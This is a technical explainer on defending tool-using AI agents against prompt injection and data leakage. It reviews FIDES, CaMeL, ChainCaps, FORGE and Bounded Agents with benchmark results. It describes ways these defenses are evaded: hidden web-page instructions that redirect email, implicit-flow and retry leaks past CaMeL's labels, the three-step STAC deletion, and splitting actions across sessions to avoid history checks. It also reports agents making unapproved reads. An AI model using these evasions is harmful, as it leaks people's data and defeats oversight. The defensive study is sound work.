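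Adding a tool can make the analysis out of date. A 51st tool creates up to 101 new edges (51² − 50²) and may connect tools that had no path between them. The company should repeat the search whenever the tool list changes, and the gateway can block new tools until the search is done. Snyk's *Agent Scan* can scan employees' machines at regular intervals, but it won't detect a new tool until the next scan. It also has to start local MCP servers to read their tool descriptions, so a malicious server could do damage during the scan.

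Finally, the graph contains many paths that no agent would take. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) reports 23,866 potentially sensitive operations in 65 of 67 agent code repositories, and treats each as a place to start looking rather than a vulnerability. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports that a search of 15,452 MCP server repositories produced 549 groups of suspicious paths, and that human reviewers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths.

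ChainFuzzer's language model removes chains that an agent wouldn't plausibly use for a realistic task. This saves time, but it may also remove chains that prompt injection makes possible. For example, a user who asks for posts about a conference doesn't expect the agent to email a configuration file, but an instruction hidden in one of the posts could cause it to. The company should rank implausible chains lower but keep any that untrusted text could trigger.

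### Choosing a repair

There are three main ways to repair a dangerous path:

| Repair | In the pay report | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool | The agent drafts the email and Dana sends it | An extra step for Dana | Salaries can still leave through `fetch_url` |
| Split the agent | One agent collects benchmarks, and another reads salaries and sends the email | Two agents to maintain | The agent with the salaries can include too much detail by mistake |
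| Require approval | Dana approves every outside email and web request | Frequent interruptions | Dana may approve without reading |

Removing a tool gives the most certain protection, provided the company removes the right one. Without `send_email`, the agent still has all three properties because `fetch_url` can also send data out. Replacing `fetch_url` with a benchmark file that the company has checked would eliminate the untrusted content, but the agent could then use only the benchmarks in that file.

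Splitting the agent applies the principle of separation of duty, which keeps one party from controlling every step of a sensitive process. Whether the split removes the dangerous path depends on what the two agents can send each other. If the web agent passes on free text, that text can include an instruction hidden in a page, and the dangerous path remains. If it can send only job titles from a fixed list and a number for each, a malicious page can falsify the benchmarks but can't give the other agent instructions.

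Meta also suggests changing an agent's access partway through a session. The pay-report agent could search the web, then lose all ability to communicate externally before it opens the spreadsheet. Blocking only web access wouldn't be enough, because the hidden instruction would still be in the model's input and the agent could still send email.

Requiring approval keeps every tool available but risks approval fatigue. For the pay report, the company should therefore split the agent and require approval only for outside email. The web agent never receives the salaries, so its requests don't need approval. If the summarizer runs inside the company, a new search of the graph finds only one way for the salaries to leave, which is the outside email that Dana reads before it goes to Kim.

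## Tracking data through a chain of tool calls

To tell whether the email in front of Dana contains salaries, the system has to follow the data while the agent works. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, carries the label through every operation, and checks the label at the sink. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976, and researchers later used the idea to catch smartphone apps that leak private data. Since 2025, several groups have adapted it to AI agents.

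### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read the value, and the integrity label records whether it comes from a trusted source. When the agent combines values, only people who may read every input may read the result, and one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For the pay report, the labels might be:

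| Value | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | Dana, Lee | Yes |
| Benchmark page | Anyone | No |
| Summary of both | Dana, Lee | No |

The system checks these labels just before a tool call. One policy allows a call with serious consequences only if the call depends on trusted data alone. Another allows a call to send data only to people who may read that data, so it would block an email of the summary to Kim. If the company used only the second policy, a hidden instruction on the benchmark page could still make the agent send an email, but the salaries could go only to Dana or Lee.

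### FIDES: hiding untrusted text from the planner

The first policy causes trouble for an ordinary agent. Once the agent has read a web page, the page is part of the model's input, and the system has to treat every later call as untrusted. FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, avoids this by hiding the page from the model that chooses the tool calls:

1. The agent fetches the benchmark page. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
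2. The model asks a second, quarantined language model to compare the page with the salaries. The quarantined model has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable.
3. The model calls `send_email` with Kim's address and the name of the second variable. FIDES inserts the text and checks the labels.

The hidden instruction never reaches the model that chooses the calls, so it can't redirect the email, but it can still make the quarantined model write a misleading report. A company that accepts that risk can allow untrusted text in the message while requiring a trusted recipient. FIDES would still block the email to Kim, because she isn't allowed to read the salaries.

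Sometimes the agent has to learn something from the hidden text, such as whether the page contains any benchmarks. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, which leaves no room for an instruction. But Zhou and Zhang give the example of asking a source whether a draft is approved for external release. A "yes" from the wrong source could send confidential data out of the company, so the system also has to check whether that source has the authority to answer.

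Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they removed misjudged cases, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. The last result is weaker evidence of how FIDES would perform in a company, because they marked a data field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, while a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

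The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. These are the shares of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| AgentDojo suite | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

With checks on for both agents, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent. It did worse on travel tasks, where the policies allowed most tools to act on untrusted data and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, the average advantage grew to 16 points. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed only 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

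Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that developers can now add FIDES to agents built with Microsoft Agent Framework. In that framework, labels mark content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. Microsoft also documents a "user-identity" label for confidentiality.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan in advance

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, which commits the agent to a plan before it reads any outside data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that a privileged model, which sees only the user's request and other trusted text, writes the plan as a short program. If Dana had named Kim in her request, the program might be:

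```
pay    = read_file("hr/salaries.xlsx")
market = fetch_url("https://benchmarks.example/hr")
report = ask_quarantined_model("Compare these", pay, market)
send_email("kim@consultant.example", report)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, it runs a policy function that checks those records and allows or denies the call. The benchmark page can't add a fifth line to the program or change the address in the fourth, because the program was written before the agent fetched the page.

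*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the data that passes through it. If the program looked up Kim's address on a web page, whoever wrote the page could choose who receives the report, even if every line ran as planned. CaMeL needs the labels to catch this.

Later tests by other researchers found that CaMeL is very secure but prevents a lot of ordinary work. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded in the full AgentDojo benchmark, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, which may have lowered its score.

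Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separately measured how policy checks affect task completion. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, CaMeL completed 67% with GPT-5.2 and 71% with another model with its policy checks off, but 37.5% with either model with them on. No attack succeeded in the runs that finished with checks on.

Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of banking task and attack, the attack needed a tool that the plan would never include. A request to summarize recent transactions, for example, produces no call that sends money. Fixing the plan in advance is usually enough to defeat these attacks, so only the other 47 combinations really test the labels.

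Their own agent, Randori, recovers much of the lost work through endorsement, which is explicit permission for untrusted data to influence a protected action. The model has to write each endorsement into its plan before the agent reads any outside data. Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both cases, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't be used to distinguish a genuine instruction from a false one in the same file. Refusing all payments based on the file would block these attacks, but it would also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

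Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the plan before it runs, so an agent doesn't work on a task for an hour before its last step is refused. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that pass work to one another. If `hr-assistant` sends salaries to `summarizer` as plain text, the salaries lose their labels, and untrusted text can enter the second agent's instructions. The paper's system sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached to the data.

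### ChainCaps: where a value may still go

A list of permitted readers doesn't cover every restriction a company might want. Dana is allowed to see the salaries on her screen, but the company might not want them emailed, even to her. ChainCaps, built by Jiang and colleagues, therefore gives each value a budget, the set of sinks it may still reach. An MCP proxy between the agent and its tools tracks the budgets, so neither the agent nor the tools need to change.

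Each entry in a budget combines an operation with a scope, such as sending email to addresses at `example.com`. Permission for a wide scope includes every narrower scope within it, so this entry also covers an email to Lee. The company writes a manifest for each tool that sets the initial budget of the data the tool reads, lists the sinks it can use and limits the budget of its output.

Two rules do the rest. When tool t produces an output y from inputs x₁ to xₖ, the budget of y is:

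B(y) = Limit(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ)

Before a tool uses a sink, the proxy determines from the call's arguments which permission the call needs. It allows the call only if every value that contributed to those arguments has that permission in its budget.

Suppose the company lets the agent display salaries but not send them, and lets it display or email benchmarks. `summarize` adds no restriction of its own:

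```
B(salaries)      = {display}
B(benchmarks)    = {display, email}
Limit(summarize) = {display, email}

B(summary) = {display, email} ∩ {display} ∩ {display, email}
           = {display}
```

Dana can read the summary on her screen. When the agent calls `send_email`, the proxy blocks the call because `email` isn't in the summary's budget. Even if the agent translates the summary, reformats it or merges it with ten public documents, the result's budget is still only `{display}`.

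The budget depends on the summary's source, not its contents, so a report with one company-wide average has the same budget as one that lists every employee. If the file store offers averages as a separate operation, the company can give those averages the budget `{display, email}`.

### Why a budget can't grow

Jiang and colleagues prove that no chain of tools can give data a permission its sources lacked, a property they call non-amplification. They prove it by following a value through the chain.

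When data first enters, its budget is the one the company assigned to its source. The budget of a tool's output is an intersection in which each input's budget is one of the sets, so it is a subset of every input's budget. The same holds for inputs that came from earlier tools, all the way back to the sources. The budget of any value is therefore a subset of the initial budget of every source that contributed to it.

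Suppose the proxy allows an email. The permission to send it was in the budget of every value that contributed to the email, so it must also have been in the initial budget of every source. If the salary file never had that permission, the proxy will block any email derived from it. This holds for a chain of any length, whether or not the model resists an attack.

The proof assumes that the manifests are right and that the proxy tracks every source that contributed. If someone mistakenly gives the salary file the budget `{display, email}`, the proxy will allow the salaries to be emailed, which doesn't contradict the theorem.

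### A signed one-time exception

Sometimes the company does want to release restricted data, which is called declassification. Suppose the head of HR agrees that Kim may have this particular report. ChainCaps handles this with a signed token, which might contain:

```
Request:    send_email to kim@consultant.example
Sources:    hr/salaries.xlsx, benchmarks.example/hr
Number:     7731, valid once
Signature:  HMAC-SHA256(secret key, the fields above)
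```

The proxy still finds that the summary's budget doesn't permit email. It then checks the token's signature, compares the request and sources with the call, and confirms that nobody has used the token. If all three checks pass, it sends the email and cancels the token. The summary's budget remains `{display}`, so sending another email requires a new token.

The request should also include a hash of the email's text. Otherwise the head of HR might approve a page of averages, and the agent could then send a table of names from the same file.

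### Testing ChainCaps

Jiang and colleagues tested ChainCaps on 82 tasks, of which 56 were attacks and 26 were ordinary work such as preparing reports. They ran each task three times on five models, with and without the proxy:

| Model | Attack success without ChainCaps | Attack success with ChainCaps | Ordinary tasks completed with ChainCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
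| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0.0% | 96% |

Without the proxy, every model completed all the ordinary tasks. The proxy added a median of 0.13 milliseconds to each tool call.

The tasks concentrate on dangerous combinations of tools, so the rates without ChainCaps aren't estimates of how often ordinary company agents leak data. The test also counted an attack as successful when restricted data reached or triggered a sink outside its budget. ChainCaps is designed to prevent this, so low rates were likely wherever the proxy could track the data. The remaining failures are more informative, and mostly occurred when the agent wrote a script to run later, passed data through shell commands or followed instructions hidden in outside content. A proxy that monitors only tool calls can fail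 to track data inside a script or shell.

Jiang and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks through ChainCaps and two alternatives. ChainCaps blocked 24–63% of the recordings, depending on the model. The alternative based on FIDES blocked 8–24%, and the one based on PFI, which isolates tools from one another, blocked 3–14%. ChainCaps's figures are close to the share of attacks that succeeded without any defense, so they are probably this low because many recordings contain no harmful call to block.

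The comparison is weak evidence about the real FIDES, because Jiang and colleagues built both alternatives themselves and acknowledge that neither is a full copy. Their version of FIDES gives each value a single sensitivity level, whereas Costa and colleagues also describe reader lists that shrink by intersection, much as budgets do. The replay also leaves out the hidden variables and the quarantined model. It does show that a single level is too crude when a company has many sinks. Distinguishing every combination of ten sinks would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, labels, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries.

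### The cost of good labels

Writing the manifests is the main practical difficulty. Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of care:

| Who wrote the manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100% | 100% |
| People following a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| People without guidance (naive) | 27.3% | 50% |

The naive manifests also stopped half of the ordinary work. The blocking percentages match 11, 10 and 3 blocked attacks out of 11, so this part of the test may have been small. Still, a checklist seems to provide most of the benefit. ChainCaps also includes a program that checks for common mistakes, such as a scope that covers every address.

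If a tool has no manifest, the proxy guesses from the tool's name and description whether it can send data out or change something, and blocks the tool if so. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, the proxy identified every sink this way but also flagged many harmless tools. Its guesses could help a company decide which manifests to write first.

### Why the model's context makes labels spread

A program that adds two numbers has two known inputs, but a language model works from everything in its context, and the proxy can't tell which parts influenced a particular word. After the agent reads the salary file, a harmless-looking phrase such as "pay is competitive" could be based on the salaries or just a guess.

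ChainCaps therefore keeps a budget for the whole context. Whenever a value enters the context, the proxy intersects the value's budget with the context's, and anything the model writes afterwards inherits the result. This is conservative, but when Jiang and colleagues turned it off, ChainCaps blocked 7 percentage points fewer attacks in a replay test.

The order of the calls then matters. Suppose the agent in the pay report reads the spreadsheet first. The context's budget becomes `{display}`. Searching for benchmarks sends data to an outside server, so the proxy will block the search even if the search terms are harmless. If the agent fetches the benchmarks first, both steps can go ahead. An agent could plan for this if it knew the budgets, but otherwise it will only see that its search failed.

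Restrictions also build up over a long session. If Dana asks for the pay report in the morning and a public job advertisement in the afternoon, the salaries in the context could stop the agent from posting the advertisement. ChainCaps can reset the context's budget between tasks. On a set of difficult but harmless tasks, this reduced the share it wrongly blocked from 45% to 20%. The harness must clear the model's context at the same time. Otherwise, the model would still have the salaries while the proxy treated the context as unrestricted.

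Hiding data in variables, as FIDES does, is another way to keep restrictions from spreading. Costa and colleagues also mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the new answer needs only their labels.

### What labels still miss

All these systems follow data that the agent copies, summarizes or sends. Information can also leak through the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent emails Kim "please call me" only if someone at the company earns more than $500,000. The message contains no salary, but if Kim knows the rule, she can infer that someone earns more than that. Specialists call this an implicit flow.

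CaMeL can catch the simple case, because its interpreter can label everything that happens inside a condition based on a secret. Garby and colleagues found that it misses a less direct version, adapted here to salaries:

```
low  = True
high = True
if top_salary > 500000: low = False
if low: high = False
if high: send_email("kim@consultant.example", "please call me")
```

If the top salary is above $500,000, the third line sets `low` to false and labels it secret. The fourth line then leaves `high` unchanged, so it is still true and labeled public. The last line sends the email, and CaMeL allows this because the condition contains no secret. If the top salary is lower, no email goes out, so Kim learns either way whether it is above $500,000.

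They also found that inserting an untrusted value into text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. Retries can leak data too, because the loop that tries again after a failure runs outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. A program could trigger a policy block only when a salary is above some amount, then test another amount on the next attempt. Twenty such tests are enough to find any salary below about $1 million to the nearest dollar, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. An outside attacker would struggle to get such a program into CaMeL, because the privileged model never reads the attacker's text, but a dishonest employee could ask for one.

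Costa and colleagues exclude implicit flows from FIDES's guarantee because, they argue, blocking them completely would mean refusing almost every outside call after the agent has read a secret. Jiang and colleagues also exclude them, although the budget on the context would probably stop the email to Kim if the model had already read the salaries.

Garby and colleagues' language for writing agents tracks both kinds of flow, and they verified its guarantee in the proof assistant Lean. Under this guarantee, a program can still leak information by failing to finish, and the guarantee is weaker wherever a plan endorses untrusted data. It also treats the tools as part of the program, so it doesn't cover outside systems such as a real mail server.

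None of these systems covers information leaked through timing, such as how long the agent takes to reply. Labels also can't follow data that leaves the monitored path. For the pay report, a company should worry about direct copying first, because one email can carry the whole salary table, while an implicit flow usually reveals one answer at a time.

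## Rules about the history of an agent's actions

Data labels can keep the salaries from reaching Kim, but they don't stop an agent from destroying the salary spreadsheet, because a deletion sends no data anywhere. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, show how an agent can destroy a file without taking any step that looks dangerous. In their example, an attacker with access to a user's account makes three requests:

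1. Compress `patent_application_final.docx` into a ZIP archive, to save space.
2. Delete the original, since the archive contains everything.
3. Delete all ZIP files, because the disk is filling up and most of them are old downloads.

Each request is routine, but the second leaves the archive as the only copy of the patent application, and the third destroys that copy. A policy that judges each call separately can prevent this only by banning one of the three operations, and people have good reasons to use all of them.

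### A rule about the last copy

The company can instead write a rule about the state that earlier calls have produced. For each protected file f, the gateway keeps a set C(f) of the places that hold its contents. A successful copy or compression adds a place, and a deletion removes one. If a call would delete the files in a set D, the rule is:

deny if C(f) − D is empty for any protected file f

Applied to the three requests, it gives:

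| Call | Copies before | Copies left if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the document | original | original, archive | Allow |
| Delete the original | original, archive | archive | Allow |
| Delete all ZIP files | archive | none | Deny |

To apply the rule, the gateway has to expand "all ZIP files" into a list, check that the archive contains the document, and treat overwriting a file as a deletion. If an employee makes another copy by hand, the gateway won't count it and may block a harmless deletion. It is worse if someone has already deleted a copy that the gateway still counts, because the agent can then delete the last one.

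### What a monitor can enforce

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies the policies that a monitor can enforce if it can only observe a program's steps and stop the program before a violation. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done with other data. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, in which every violation happens at a definite step and no later step can undo it. Basin et al. (2012) give history-based access control as an example of a policy in this class.

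The last-copy rule is a safety property, but a rule that the agent must eventually restore any file it deletes is not. The agent could always restore the file later, so there is never a step at which the monitor should intervene. Adding a deadline doesn't fully solve this, because the deadline will still pass if the monitor stops the agent. A gateway that can also insert actions has more options, such as backing up a file before forwarding its deletion.

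Schneider also explains why monitors handle information flow imperfectly. Whether a secret influenced a message depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single run. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule that blocks some harmless messages too.

The paper introduces security automata to specify enforceable policies. An automaton has a set of states and a list of the steps it accepts in each one. One example forbids sending messages after reading a file. It starts in the state "no file read", and reading a file moves it to "file read", where it accepts every step except sending. Storing the state takes one bit of memory however long the program runs. This policy is much too strict for the pay report, because the agent couldn't email anyone after opening any file.

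An automaton also depends on accurate definitions. For example, "sending" has to include every way a message can leave, including routes that bypass a gateway. The agent must be unable to change the automaton's state, so the company should store that state outside the agent's machine.

### The Chinese Wall and separation of duty

Financial firms had rules of this kind long before they had agents. An analyst who knows one company's secrets must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turns this into a rule that software can apply. The system groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. A matrix with a row for each user and a column for each file records who has opened what. A user may open a file only if it belongs to a company whose files they have already opened, or to a class in which they have opened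 nothing.

Suppose Kim's consultancy holds pay data from a bank and two competing oil companies. Kim may start with any of them. Once she opens one oil company's data, she can still open the bank's, but the system will block her from opening the other oil company's. Her permissions depend on her own earlier choices, so an administrator can't write them all down in advance.

Two users can get around this rule together. One reads Oil Company A's data and copies it into the bank's file, and a colleague who works on Oil Company B reads it there. Brewer and Nash therefore add a rule that a user can't write to one company's file while able to read another company's unsanitized data. Everyone can read sanitized data, which disguises the company it came from, so Kim can still use market benchmarks.

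The matrix has to have a row for each person, not each program. If each program had its own row, a user could open both oil companies' data by using two programs. A user could do the same with two runs of an agent if every run started with an empty history.

Separation of duty can use history in a similar way. The static form never gives one person both of two conflicting permissions. The dynamic form lets a person hold both but not use them on the same transaction. For example, Dana and Lee might both be allowed to propose and approve pay rises, provided that neither approves their own proposal. An automaton for one pay rise would be:

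```
[no request]
     |  p proposes a pay rise
     v
[waiting, proposed by p]
     |  q approves, and q is not p
     v
[approved]
     |  the agent changes the salary
     v
[done]
```

In the waiting state, the automaton doesn't accept an approval by p, so the gateway refuses it. Here p and q must be the people named in the delegation tokens. If they were agents, Dana could propose a rise through `hr-assistant` and approve it through another agent.

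### FORGE: rules over a graph of events

These automata read one sequence of steps, but several agents may work at the same time and pass results to one another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph instead. Its system, FORGE, records every message, tool call and result as an event and links each event to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. A model's message is linked to everything in the model's input. Links also cross from one agent to another, so if `summarizer` sends an email, a rule can trace it back to a file that `hr-assistant` read.

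Before a call runs, FORGE combines the graph with facts about the call and the caller's verified identity, then evaluates the policy. A denial overrides any permission. Policies are written in Datalog, a language of logical rules in which a definition can refer to itself. Evaluating such rules over a finite set of facts always finishes and gives one answer.

One of the case studies stops a coding agent from publishing code until a security scanner has passed every edit. In simplified form, with the definition of dependence written out, the policy is:

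```
DependsOn(x, y) :- Edge(x, y).
DependsOn(x, z) :- Edge(x, y), DependsOn(y, z).

Covered(e) :- Edit(e), PassedScan(s), DependsOn(s, e).
Deny(a)    :- Push(a), Edit(e), not Covered(e).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". `Edge(x, y)` means that x may depend directly on y, and the second line extends this through any number of steps. An edit is covered if a successful scan depends on it, so a scan that ran before the edit doesn't count. The last line blocks publication (a "push") while any edit is uncovered.

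In the case study, the agent added a search feature that let attackers insert their own database commands. The tests passed, and the agent tried to publish the code. FORGE blocked the attempt and told the agent to run the scanner, which found the flaw. The agent fixed the code and published it after it passed the scans.

FORGE's guarantee assumes that every relevant action reaches the monitor and that the facts supplied to the policy are accurate. The second assumption is easy to violate. In the published version of the rule, a scan counts as passed if its output contains the text "PASS", which would also match a warning about a hard-coded PASSWORD. The rule also doesn't check which files the scanner examined. In FORGE's airline policy, a customer's confirmation counts wherever it appears in earlier messages, so a "yes" to one booking could authorize the next.

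Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on several kinds of work, including a system of five agents that study drug side effects. Each agent instance in that system needed approval before reading a government drug database. Over 15 trials, the agents made 40 unapproved reads without FORGE and none with it. They still reached the correct answer in every trial with FORGE. The average trial time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because blocked agents had to get approval and try again. The policy check itself typically takes less than a millisecond.

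In simulated customer service, FORGE raised average task success across three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, though Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse on the airline tasks.

The AgentDojo test compared two policies that both ran on FORGE, with GPT-4o as the agent. In every row below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

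| Additional defense | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| List of permitted tools, chosen by a model | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's label policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy checks whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from. It can therefore allow a payment after the agent has read untrusted text, whereas the label policy usually refuses it. The agent tested was AgentDojo's standard one, without FIDES's method of hiding untrusted text from the planner, so this wasn't a test of the full FIDES system.

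### Bounded Agents: limits on combinations

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, keeps a much simpler history. The system, called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), sorts tools into a few action types, such as reading, writing, deleting and sending outside the company. A gateway records which types the agents have used in a session. Each agent's scope has four parts: the resources R, action types A and classes of data D that it may use, and the combinations of actions X that it may not. When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines their scopes:

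S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent delegates to another, the second can't have permissions the first lacks, and it keeps all of the first's prohibitions. Anything the first agent has used from the task's budget, such as its allowance of irreversible actions, also counts against the second. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can reach never grow along a chain of delegations. The proof covers a single chain, so it doesn't by itself limit what several sub-agents of the same parent can do in total.

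An agent can't perform both actions in a prohibited pair during the same session, in either order. If the company prohibits reading confidential files together with sending data outside, the gateway will refuse the email to Kim once the agent has opened the spreadsheet. Longer prohibitions apply only when the actions occur in the listed order. For example, "read, write, send internally" blocks an agent from copying data into an innocent-looking file and then sending it.

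According to the second proof, if every harmful outcome requires at least one prohibited pair, no permitted sequence can produce a harmful outcome, because the gateway would have refused the second action of the pair. This depends on the list of pairs being complete and staying fixed during the session, and on the gateway checking calls one at a time.

Action types describe the pay report crudely. Like ChainCaps, the gateway would refuse even an email that contained only averages. APC lifts the ban on a pair of actions for tasks declared in advance to need both. Dana's task does need both, but the exception also allows individual salaries to be sent out. The patent application has a similar problem. A ban on "compress, delete, delete" would stop the attack, but also an agent that compresses one file and deletes two unrelated ones. The last-copy rule avoids this because it tracks particular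 files.

The tests assumed that an attacker already controlled the model. On AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, supplies the earlier steps itself, so every attack there succeeds without a defense:

| Attacks | Success without APC | Success with APC |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
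| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: deleting or removing things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: other unwanted changes | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Most of the direct-harm attacks needed only one permitted action, so a rule about combinations of actions couldn't stop them. APC also reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed during attacks by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky calls, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

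Muruaga wrote the prohibitions for each benchmark's own tools, so the zeros show what a complete list can do but don't measure how likely a company is to write one. Progent, whose rules cover individual calls and their arguments, also stopped every attack in a smaller comparison on AgentDojo. AgentDojo therefore provides little evidence that an agent needs rules about its history, and attacks like the three-step deletion are a better test of that need.

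### Histories split across sessions, agents and accounts

APC starts every session with an empty history. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants against it, and the only one that succeeded read the data in one session and sent it in another. The person deleting the patent application could get around a history rule in the same way, by making one request a day.

The company should choose where to store the history based on the harm it wants to prevent. The last-copy rule works across sessions, agents and accounts if the company stores C(f) with the file. Separation of duty needs a record attached to the pay rise. Chinese Wall rules need a record attached to the person, because people remember what they read in earlier sessions. A shared account such as `svc-hr` makes a person's record useless because it merges several people's histories.

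If the company attached a "no outside email" rule to Dana permanently, her agents could never email anyone outside the company again after one pay report. The company can instead clear the restriction when the harness clears the model's context, as with ChainCaps's budgets, because the salaries are no longer in the context. But the restriction must stay attached to any notes the agent saved. Otherwise, tomorrow's session could read the salaries from the notes without triggering the rule.

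Agents can also exchange data through a shared folder, in which case the monitor has to connect one agent's write to another's read. In one FORGE case study, four agents with different audiences, including a manager and an outside client, had separate memories and could communicate only through a monitored tool. Monitoring that tool is easier than following everything that passes through shared storage.

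### Parallel calls and changes by other people

Suppose one agent asks to delete the original document while another asks to delete the archived copy. If the gateway checks both calls before either runs, it finds two copies each time and allows both deletions, so the company loses the document entirely.

The gateway can prevent this by checking a call and updating C(f) in one indivisible step. The first deletion reduces the count to one copy before the gateway checks the second. If the first deletion fails, the gateway adds the copy back to the count. Only calls that affect the same protected file have to wait for each other, so the delay should be small.

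FORGE doesn't automatically solve this problem. It waits to decide on a call until its graph includes everything the call depends on. But neither deletion depends on the other, so FORGE might decide on one before it has recorded the other. Palumbo and colleagues also acknowledge that the graph may be incomplete when one monitored function starts several tasks at once.

Even indivisible checks don't help if Lee deletes the archive by hand just after the gateway allows the agent to delete the original. The gateway doesn't control Lee's deletion and may not detect it until later. The file store controls both deletions, so it is the best place for the rule. It could refuse anyone's request to delete the last copy, or keep deleted versions for 30 days.

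### How much history to keep

A monitor rarely needs the full log to make a decision. For the last-copy rule, it needs only the current set of copies. To detect "read, write, send internally", it needs to track only how many of those steps the session has completed, even if the agent makes thousands of other calls in between. For this reason, Schneider expected most practical policies to need only modest memory.

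FORGE keeps the whole graph, so rules can check more complicated conditions, but this requires more computation as a session grows. Palumbo and colleagues suggest updating earlier results instead of recalculating them, but leave this for future work.

A company that keeps only a few facts about its agents' actions may not be able to apply a new rule to past events. If it decides on Wednesday to protect the patent application, the gateway has no record of the copies that agents made on Monday. Someone has to search for those copies before the rule can cover them. The company should therefore keep the full audit log for longer than the data in the monitor's working memory.

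### Combinations without a rule

Removing one prohibited pair from APC's list raised the success rate of data theft on InjecAgent from 0% to 39.9%. The list for AgentDojo didn't prohibit reading followed by deleting, so four deletion attacks succeeded. Adding that pair would have stopped them, but it would also have blocked an agent that reads old files to decide which to delete.

Rules that describe a harmful outcome miss fewer cases than rules that list the ways to cause it. The last-copy rule applies whether the agent deletes the archive, overwrites it or empties the folder, as long as the gateway treats each of these actions as removing a copy. But the rule protects only files that someone has marked, and only against the kinds of loss its author anticipated. If an agent encrypted the archive and deleted the key, the gateway would still count the unreadable archive as a copy.

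## Judging whole sequences with language models and log analysis

A company can't write a rule against a harmful combination that nobody has thought of. It can instead use a detector that looks at what an agent has done so far and estimates whether the sequence as a whole is harmful. These detectors differ in what they read and how early they can act:

| Detector | What it reads | When it can intervene |
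|---|---|---|
| A language model that judges the record | Requests, tool calls and results so far | Before each call, if the gateway waits for its answer |
| A language model that tracks an approved workflow | The conversation, tool results and a saved position in the workflow | Before the agent answers each message, and when it attempts a change too early |
| A statistical comparison with usual behavior | Logged sequences of calls, sometimes with arguments and results | Usually after the calls have run |

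### Asking a model to read the record

A gateway can send the agent's history and next call to a separate language model and wait for a verdict. For the pay report, this model might flag that the agent has opened individual salaries and is now trying to email a table to an outside address, even if the company has no rule about that combination.

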